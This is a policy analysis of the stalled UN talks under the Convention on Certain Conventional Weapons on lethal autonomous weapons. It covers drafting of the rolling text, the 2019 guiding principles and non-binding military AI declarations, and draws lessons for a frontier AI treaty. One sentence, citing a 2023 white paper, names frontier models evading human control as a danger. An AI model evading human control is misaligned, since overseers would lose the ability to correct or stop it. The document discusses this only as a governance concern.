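# The stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons and their lessons for frontier AI treaties

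## What are the Geneva talks, and why compare them with an AI treaty?

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss whether the world needs new rules on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and have not yet produced a binding rule. In November 2026, they settled for two more years of talks and made no commitment to a binding treaty, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

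Scientists, company heads and some national leaders have begun to ask for international rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No treaty on frontier AI exists, so judging how one might fare means looking at how states have handled something similar. The Geneva talks are one possible comparison, but whether they are a good one depends a great deal on how the CCW works.

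### A framework treaty with five protocols

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traces the treaty to two older rules in that law, one against indiscriminate weapons and one against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The CCW applies these rules to one kind of weapon at a time.

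The main convention sets out how states join, leave and propose new rules. Almost all the prohibitions are in its five protocols, which are separate agreements annexed to the convention. The party counts below come from *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) updated in March 2025.

| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
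| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Landmines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells | 99 |

These protocols differ in strictness. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Protocol III lets states keep incendiary weapons but restricts their use, especially against or near civilians. Protocol V deals mostly with clearing up after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore take many forms short of a total ban. The ICRC campaigns for such a protocol, and in its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it calls for prohibiting the worst kinds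 and restricting the rest.

The counts also differ because states choose which protocols to accept. The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1981) requires a state that joins to accept at least two protocols and lets it add others at any time. A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so a government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others adopt it and stay out. This makes it less obvious than it first seems why any government would block one.

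The convention as a whole has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine, so most of the armies that matter for this subject are represented. Iran, North Korea, Indonesia and Ethiopia are not parties. Egypt signed the convention in 1981 but has never ratified it.

### How a new protocol comes about

The treaty allows any party to propose a protocol at any time. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, agree to hold a conference on the proposal, the UN Secretary-General must convene one and invite all states. The parties also meet annually and normally hold a Review Conference every five years. The Review Conference can consider new protocols and set new mandates, which are agreed instructions on what a negotiating or expert body may produce and by when.

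The work usually starts with discussion among experts. For autonomous weapons, the parties held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the Group is open to all parties, and diplomats do much of the talking. From 2023 until the Review Conference of November 2026, its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025).

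Each part of that phrase limited the Group. "Elements" are building blocks, not a finished treaty. An "instrument" can be any agreed document, and the last words leave open whether it would have legal force. The Group could therefore draft possible rules, which its chair did in successive versions known as the rolling text, but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. It met for ten days a year and had to report to the Review Conference. That conference gave the talks a new mandate, under which states are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press.

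The step after discussion is a mandate to negotiate. The ICRC (2026) urged the Group to send its elements to the Review Conference as the basis for such a mandate, with negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. If the parties had agreed, their delegates would have negotiated the text of a protocol and then submitted it for adoption.

The CCW adopts decisions by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. Each party therefore holds something close to a veto. Consensus is still weaker than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state can join a consensus while putting serious reservations about the text on record.

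The convention's articles do not mention consensus. They require only that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021), the delegates could not agree on how to vote. At the second Review Conference, the president stated that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote (CCW Second Review Conference, *Final Document*, 2001).

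An adopted protocol binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it through their domestic procedures, and it enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents. Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, took only about five years. The 2001 Review Conference set up an expert group, the parties adopted the protocol in 2003, and it took effect in 2006. Experts also discussed new rules on cluster munitions and anti-vehicle mines, but the parties adopted none. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted far longer than those that led to Protocol V, and they have not yet produced a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

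### What counts as an autonomous weapon

UN papers use the longer name "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's December draft, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The Group accepted this working definition only provisionally, and UNODA lists a newer rolling text from June 2026 and two later draft reports.

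Suppose a soldier is steering a small attack drone by radio, watching its camera feed, when the enemy jams the signal. A simple drone would hover, turn back or crash. A more advanced one has software that can recognise a tank, so it keeps searching the area by itself, finds a vehicle that fits the stored pattern and dives into it. Nobody chose that vehicle, and the drone had been working as an autonomous weapon since the link failed.

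A weapon can still meet the working definition if a person sets the type of target in advance, as when the soldier tells the drone to look only for tanks. It can also meet the definition without killing anyone, despite the word "lethal", since the drone might destroy an empty vehicle. But suppose the soldier selects one particular tank on the screen, the link drops, and the drone holds its course to that tank. At least on a plain reading, this case falls outside the definition because a person selected the target.

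Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the Geneva definition, because a person still decides whether to strike. Such a program might search aerial images and intercepted calls and give an officer a ranked list of suspected enemy positions. However much the list influences the officer, the officer chooses whether to attack and with what.

The boundary between autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets is less clear in practice than on paper. The same recognition model could run on a drone or on an analyst's computer, and an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds adds very little judgement. The rolling text asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law still applies to recommendation software, but a treaty built on the Group's definition would add no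 further rules for it.

### What a frontier AI treaty might contain

Researchers introduced the term "frontier AI" in a July 2023 white paper. They explained in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they meant highly capable foundation models that could threaten public safety and global security. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many different tasks.) Their examples of danger included help with acquiring weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical software and evasion of human control. The usual definition, and the one that matters here, is the most capable general models of the day, whether or not they are dangerous. Unlike blinding lasers, which are the same thing now as in 1995, the models that meet this definition change as more capable ones appear.

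A treaty on such models would probably bind governments, which would then regulate the companies that build them. It might require each state to have new models tested for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents to the other parties. It might go further and limit training, for instance by capping computing power or requiring a pause until a model has passed certain tests. It would also need verification, a way for parties to check that the others are complying. Speakers raised several of these measures at a UN meeting on AI and security in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting incidents, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure what models can do, and Anthropic's chief executive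 Dario Amodei asked for ways to evaluate models and verify compliance.

States could put almost any of this in a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for those that join, or in soft norms, which are principles, declarations or commitments without legal force. Talks meant to produce a binding instrument sometimes produce soft norms instead. Ebo and Prizeman recall that states originally expected a 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms to negotiate a binding instrument, but it produced a political programme of action. The eleven guiding principles that the Group adopted in the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2019 are also soft norms.

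### Why people set the two side by side

Campaigners already treat the two subjects as related. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, works on both. Its founder, Max Tegmark, criticised the Geneva outcome in November 2026. Two months earlier, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, had responded on the institute's behalf to calls at the UN to rein in a race towards superintelligence. CoinGeek, a trade news site, described a campaign for international "red lines" on AI whose examples included weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents.

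A better reason for the comparison than shared campaigners is that both subjects involve dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Software that picks out a vehicle in a camera image can help a car brake or a drone strike, and a model that finds flaws in computer code can help people repair or exploit them. No government wants to ban the underlying technology, so negotiators have to base rules on uses, abilities or safeguards while the technology keeps changing. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who took part in the November talks, told the Associated Press that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy".

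The Geneva talks and a frontier AI treaty also share the problem of rivalry between states. In both cases, the states that lead in the technology have the most to lose if they accept limits and a competitor ignores them. Some of these states are the same, above all the United States and China. The Geneva talks have also run longer than any other attempt at a treaty on an application of AI, leaving more than a decade of drafts and national positions to examine.

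The comparison with Geneva is still open to doubt. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a similar dispute over nuclear treaties, which some people find instructive for AI and others regard as a distraction from what is new about it. A CCW protocol mostly governs what armies do with a weapon in war, while a frontier AI treaty would govern what a handful of companies build in peacetime. The Geneva record is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier AI treaty should contain. It is more useful for understanding how rival states agree on a text, or fail to, and it raises three questions about that process.

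One question is which forum, if any, would suit a treaty on frontier AI. In the CCW, a single party can block a decision. In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, a majority is enough, and the committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its 2025 session. Willing states can also negotiate a separate treaty outside the consensus body, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

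Another question is about holdout states, which block agreement or refuse to join a treaty even though their participation matters to its effect. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result in November 2026. If the states that build the most advanced systems will not accept a treaty, are the other states better off with a treaty that excludes them or with a weaker one that the holdouts might sign?

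The last is about legal form. Governments could begin with non-binding norms on frontier AI and try to make them binding later, or insist on binding rules from the start. The 2023 mandate for the weapons talks put off the same choice for years by leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. Did the delay help the states that wanted a treaty, or the ones that did not?

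## What did the talks produce before the 2026 Review Conference?

By September 2026, the Geneva talks had produced a non-binding set of "elements" that all 128 CCW parties could accept. It defines autonomous weapons and lists possible rules for them. Nearly all the drafting took place after 2023. In the ten years before that, the parties mostly agreed to keep talking, and their main product was the guiding principles of 2018 and 2019.

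### Ten years of discussion

The parties took up the subject in November 2013, when they agreed at their annual meeting to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. They held two more, in 2015 and 2016. Governments could compare views at these meetings, but nobody had authority to draft rules. The Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, and the Group first met in November 2017.

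The formal group was slow to produce results. In August 2018, a session attended by 88 states ran into the early hours of an unscheduled sixth day. The only recommendation the states could agree on was to keep exploring "options for an outcome", according to *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN.

Many states made the first major push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia, India and the United States were among the opponents, and the consensus rule allowed them to block it. The conference instead gave the Group ten more days of meetings, in March and July 2022 (United Nations, 2022).

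Those ten days produced very little. The first draft of the 2022 report set out possible elements of an agreement and the kinds of human control it might require. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*, from the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, says that a handful of states rejected the details, so the Group deleted them and adopted the rest. A joint statement by 52 states did not save a draft by Ambassador Damico of Brazil, who chaired the Group in 2022 and 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*, by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and other states already investing in the technology. Both organisations judge a report by how close it comes to a treaty. Still, one would expect the pattern they describe from a consensus body with a deadline, because deleting a disputed paragraph is the quickest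 way to finish.

In November 2023, the parties gave the Group its three-year mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. A Russian objection over procedure had taken up more than a day of the meeting. The mandate left the legal form open and allowed for "other possible measures", so it did not commit the parties to an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described this as the lowest common denominator. The campaign suspected that the mandate's length was meant to keep the subject out of the General Assembly, where military powers have no veto.

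That may be right about the motive, but the vague wording was also useful to the other side. Governments that opposed a treaty could now help draft rules without conceding that the rules would ever bind them, and governments that wanted a treaty could write something that closely resembled one.

### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, wrote the first rolling text from proposals states had made earlier in 2024. He introduced it at that year's August session and kept revising it over the next two years, as delegations commented in formal sessions and informal consultations.

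Stop Killer Robots reported that the definition alone took up nearly three days of the August session. Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, for Reaching Critical Will, that the Group could not be further from agreeing on a meaningful outcome. In den Bosch still issued further versions of the text in November 2024, in March, May and December 2025, and in June 2026. He then put the June version into the Group's draft final report.

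The December 2025 version has five parts. The first is the definition. The second states that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and places its duties on people and states, not on machines. The third contains the prohibitions and restrictions. The fourth calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training and steps against bias in data before a weapon is used. The fifth covers responsibility, including a duty on states to have ways of investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

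The text follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The prohibited tier covers weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as those that are by nature indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering. It also covers any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. For example, the text would prohibit an army from releasing a swarm of drones over a city for a week, with instructions to attack anything that resembles a military vehicle, if nobody could predict where the drones would strike or who would be nearby.

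Armies could use other autonomous weapons under conditions, and the main condition is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This does not mean that a person must approve each strike, since a weapon that waited for approval would not be acting autonomously. People have to set the limits beforehand. The GGE on LAWS draft lists several ways to do so:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal questions
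- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning as it goes
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself

"Context-appropriate" means that these limits can vary. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea might need little more than a fixed arc of fire and an off switch, while a drone that hunts vehicles near a town would need much tighter limits.

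The prohibited tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it. The restrictions are more specific, but the draft mostly says that states "should" apply them. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a new ban, absent from the chair's draft, on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to picture a realistic battle in which using them would not seriously risk breaking the law, for instance by attacking soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

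### The statement by 42 states

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that year's second session, 42 states declared in a statement that the rolling text was good enough to work from. They called the text "a work in progress" but said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted the statement, and *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists all 42 signatories.

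Some sources, including the ICRC's *Working paper* (2025), give the number as 39. Both figures are correct, because 39 of the signatories were parties to the CCW and the other three, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, were observers. Observers can endorse a statement, but only parties decide on a mandate, so 39 is the better number for judging how close the CCW was to negotiations.

The signatories included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, which have substantial armed forces. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Turkey and the United Kingdom did not sign. The passages that Varella quotes do not demand a binding treaty, although many of the signatories wanted one.

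Support grew over the following year. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November 2025, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties. Those 66 are a narrow majority of the 128 parties, but the body works by consensus, so a majority cannot set a mandate.

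### What changed between drafts

The definition caused the longest arguments. In September 2025, the draft covered weapons that "select and engage" targets, and a few delegations wanted to add "identify". Some delegates took this word to mean recognising an object that fits a stored description, while others took it to mean working out the description in the first place, which few weapons can do. Under the second meaning, a drone that hunts tanks would fall outside the definition as long as a person had told it what a tank looks like. The December draft included "identify" but closed this gap with a clause on targets that a person sets in advance.

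Delegates had argued about the word "lethal" for a decade. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it. Others, including Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland, replied that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill. In den Bosch kept the word, but the clause covering non-lethal uses removed most of its effect. Varella suspected that some governments were prolonging the debate to delay negotiations, though she accepted that others had technical reasons.

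Before the Group adopted its report in September 2026, in den Bosch explained for the record that the final definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegations had proposed using a weapon's purpose or main function instead, but the Group did not accept this. On his reading, a weapon that normally waits for an operator's approval still counts if it can also attack without that approval.

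He also clarified a late addition about a "specific group of targets". If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets. If they only name a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the weapon to find examples, it remains within the definition. After two years of argument, the definition was more precise and still covered most of the weapons that people worry about.

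The December 2025 draft included a paragraph on manufacturing, later removed, which said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. It made an exception for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures, which In den Bosch had taken from the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers considered the exception a loophole.

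On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch removed the whole paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, but changing it to "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations, so he left the matter to any future negotiations.

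Austria and Brazil immediately expressed regret at the deletion. Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines followed later that day, according to a second United Nations transcript, and the Cuban delegate said that most of those in the room had supported the paragraph. Without the paragraph, the text contains much less about making and selling these weapons than about using them.

The December draft also dropped a request that states ensure the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return, arguing that human control means little without these qualities. By July 2026, the draft again included all four, but applied them to how the weapons operate and function rather than to their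 effects. Chile complained that the September revision no longer gave "explainable" the same standing as the other three.

That word was the hardest to keep partly because engineers can test whether image-recognition software is reliable without being able to explain why it classed a particular vehicle as a tank. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations also had a legal objection, because they did not regard the terms in this paragraph as agreed concepts in humanitarian law.

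The 2025 drafts also included a request that states use autonomous weapons only against military objects, which the ICRC understood to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This request had been removed by July 2026. The ICRC wanted it restored because other targets can change status quickly. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again when an autonomous weapon finds it that afternoon.

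### The report of September 2026

Until the last evening, it was unclear whether the talks would produce a report. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters on 4 September, cited diplomats who said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the past six months and that Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines. The United States had also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the text. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington wanted a deal.

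The Group adopted the report by consensus that night. The following week, in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to his account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report kept the definition, the prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement with details of how people should exercise it, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The basic structure of the rolling text was therefore intact.

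The wording had become weaker in places. The Turkish delegation and in den Bosch both referred to "control and human judgement" in the final text, where the December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that some of the control may be automatic. Austria told the committee that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. It found the result well below its expectations but still a solid basis for negotiations.

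The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the Group might continue its work. Neither recommendation included a mandate to negotiate. In den Bosch had decided early in 2026 to leave the next steps to the conference.

### Stalled, or agreed on everything but the form?

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The parties had taken up the subject almost thirteen years earlier, so that description is fair evidence that the talks had stalled. In September 2026 there was no binding rule, no mandate to negotiate one, and no agreement that one was needed. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle any of the issues left open in the final week.

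The other reading is that states had converged on the substance but still could not agree on its legal form. The best evidence is the contrast with 2022, when a few objections emptied the report. In 2026, the Group kept a definition, prohibitions and practical measures despite objections from more powerful states. Outside observers had not counted on this. A year earlier, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, had considered it likely that the Group might not reach consensus on the outstanding issues. Two organisations that wanted a much stronger text also thought there was enough to start with. The ICRC said so of the July draft, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said so of the adopted version.

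The second reading is more accurate, but it overstates the agreement. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text only reflected obligations that states already had. It added that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report, then told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. These governments had agreed that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that human control matters, but they had not agreed to change anything they were doing.

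The substance of the text is also hard to separate from its legal form. On 3 September, Portugal urged other delegations to be flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty, and France made a similar point. Some governments probably accepted wording that they would have fought over in a treaty. The opposite happened with the manufacturing ban, which was dropped entirely because delegates could not agree on a verb. Leaving the legal form open made it easier to agree on a text, but it also left unclear how many of the 128 parties would accept the same text as law.

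## Did the 2019 guiding principles change anything?

The CCW parties had agreed on a non-binding text once before, when they endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in November 2019. Seven years is long enough to look for effects. Later drafts borrowed some of the principles' language, but it is much harder to show that any government bought, reviewed or used a weapon differently because of them.

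### The eleven principles

The principles take up one page at the end of the 2019 report by the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties and cover seven subjects.

| Subject | Principles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | (a), (h) | Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. States should consider how the technology might help them uphold the law. |
| Human responsibility | (b), (c), (i) | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. The interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use, and its form depends partly on the context and the weapon. Policymakers should not treat machines as if they were human. |
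| Accountability | (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. |
| Weapons review | (e), (g) | States must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal, as their existing obligations require. They should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment. |
| Security and proliferation | (f) | States should consider physical security, hacking, terrorist groups and the spread of the weapons. |
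| Peaceful uses | (j) | Talks and policies in the CCW should not hold back civilian technology. |
| Forum | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject. |

The 2019 guiding principles do not define an autonomous weapon or add any new prohibition. They also set no limits on where an army may use one, for how long or against what.

Principle (e), which looks like the strictest of the eleven, repeats a duty that many states already had. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States is not a party, and it said in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) that it does not regard the article as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It could still accept principle (e) because the principle only covers reviews "in accordance with States'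 obligations under international law". Richard Moyes pointed out the effect of this phrase in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British organisation with the same name as the treaty article.

Moyes thought several other principles added little or nothing. No state in the talks had argued that these weapons were exempt from humanitarian law, so he saw principle (a) as rejecting a position that nobody held. Principle (j) responds to a worry that rules on weapons might hamper civilian technology. Moyes replied that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers had clearly not affected civilian technology, and that governments were unlikely to outlaw sensors and computers by accident.

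### From ten to eleven

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted the first ten guiding principles in August 2018. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2018) describes discussions of a binding instrument, a political declaration and further work on applying existing law. One view was that no further legal measures were needed. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the session, reported that many states wanted a treaty or a declaration. The Group adopted neither, but kept ten "possible guiding principles" in its report.

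The 2018 list made people responsible for the use of weapons but didn't address how people should interact with those weapons. In 2019, the Group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, listed third as principle (c). It did not change the wording of the other ten. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition. Moyes also found it useful, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", because it gave little guidance on what the interaction should consist of.

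States endorsed the principles politically but did not make them legally binding, so a government that ignores one breaks the law only if it also breaks another rule that binds it. In the opening paragraph, states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so any delegation could reopen any of them. The 2019 meeting allowed the Group to develop the principles further and told it to consider them in its recommendations, as a starting point for more work.

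### Citation and conduct

The most direct test came in 2020, when Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the Group, invited states to explain how they were putting the principles into practice at home. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) described the invitation in its own reply. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes commentaries from Australia, Austria, China, Cuba, Finland, France and Germany, among others.

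The American commentary mostly described what the Pentagon was already doing. For principle (c), it recommended trained operators, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and controls that trained people could readily understand. It attributed such practices to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. For principle (f), it quoted the directive's requirement for anti-tamper mechanisms. The directive dates from November 2012, almost six years before the first ten principles, so it cannot have been a response to them.

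Canada gave a similar answer. The Government of Canada's *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022) states that the country implements principle (a) through its national legal review of all weapons, including those with autonomous functions. This review is a real safeguard, but Canada would need it even if the Group had not written principle (a).

France and Germany promoted the principles through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. They presented all eleven, unchanged, as a political declaration and encouraged states to apply them worldwide.

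Kārkliņš summarized the commentaries in a paper that listed six recurring areas of agreement. One, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, was that states still had to work out what type and degree of human involvement the law requires. States thus agreed that principle (c) had left the main question open. The exercise then lost momentum. Russia had stayed away from the September 2020 meeting, which was held partly online, and later insisted that the meeting had no official status. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) links this dispute to the last-minute postponement of the 2020 annual CCW meeting. The Group discussed the principles again in 2021 but could not agree on any conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

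A government that changed its conduct, rather than just citing the principles, might start reviewing weapons it had not reviewed before, turn down a purchase, redesign a system or restrict how its troops use one. Evidence that it did so because of the principles would also help. The United States is a good test case because its written policy is unusually detailed and it revised that policy in January 2023, after the principles were in place.

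The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical requirements and a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must make, but it still did not forbid any autonomous weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) concluded that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the old one. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the revision, the standards it listed for AI in weapons were its own AI Ethical Principles and responsible AI strategy, along with the law of war and applicable treaties, which already applied. The announcement gives little sign that the Geneva principles influenced the revision.

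There is even less evidence about actual reviews. Under the directive, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons. In 2019, the US Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through this process. When Human Rights Watch and others asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. In June 2026, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

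The principles may still have had effects that outsiders cannot see, because armies keep weapons reviews secret. A lawyer may have used principle (c) to argue for a better off switch, for example. But the visible changes have domestic causes. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, DefenseScoop reported. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS.

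### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023, governments also began writing non-binding statements on military AI outside the CCW. These cover much more than autonomous weapons, and states choose whether to endorse them. The two main sets are the US-led Political Declaration and the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

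| Statement | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The Political Declaration has ten measures, and its first endorsers were mostly American allies and partners. China was not among the 45 countries that had endorsed it by November 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. India, Israel and Russia were also missing from that month's list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Turkey and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration,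 but neither signed the 2025 Geneva statement calling for negotiations. Governments seem to find it easier to endorse good practice than to start talks that might end in a treaty.

The declaration had some follow-up that the guiding principles lacked. In March 2024, the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). It depended heavily on American leadership, however. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, were describing the training and support for other countries as work "previously done" and suggesting that the REAIM summits take it over.

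The summits were losing support too. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the outcome document, which contains 20 principles, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. The number had risen to 40 by the time RSIS published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) later that month. An undated list from Spain's foreign ministry, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

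Sources disagree about China's earlier position. RSIS states that China endorsed the 2023 document but declined to endorse the 2024 one, while Reuters reported that about 60 nations, not including China, backed a "blueprint" at both summits. The blueprint was the 2024 document, so Reuters probably conflated the two summits, and the table uses RSIS's account.

The 2026 document required little of states, so its demands do not easily explain the drop in support. RSIS found that it left out three of the five main recommendations from the summits' own expert commission, including a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. States agreed to share information about national oversight only where consistent with national security. Horowitz and Kahn blame the wider political split, especially between the United States and Europe, and argue that countries unsure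 of their standing with the United States hesitate to sign statements it might oppose.

The United States had led one of these statements and endorsed two others, but it declined to endorse the fourth after a change of government. It did not have to withdraw from anything or explain itself to other parties. A non-binding commitment on frontier AI would be just as easy to drop.

### An excuse or a foundation?

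Campaigners worried early on that governments would treat the guiding principles as the final outcome. Human Rights Watch (2020) told the Group that the principles were never meant to be an end in themselves and did not fulfil the Group's mandate. Moyes complained more specifically that France and Germany, which had promised to work for a political declaration, could relabel the principles as one and argue that they had kept their promise.

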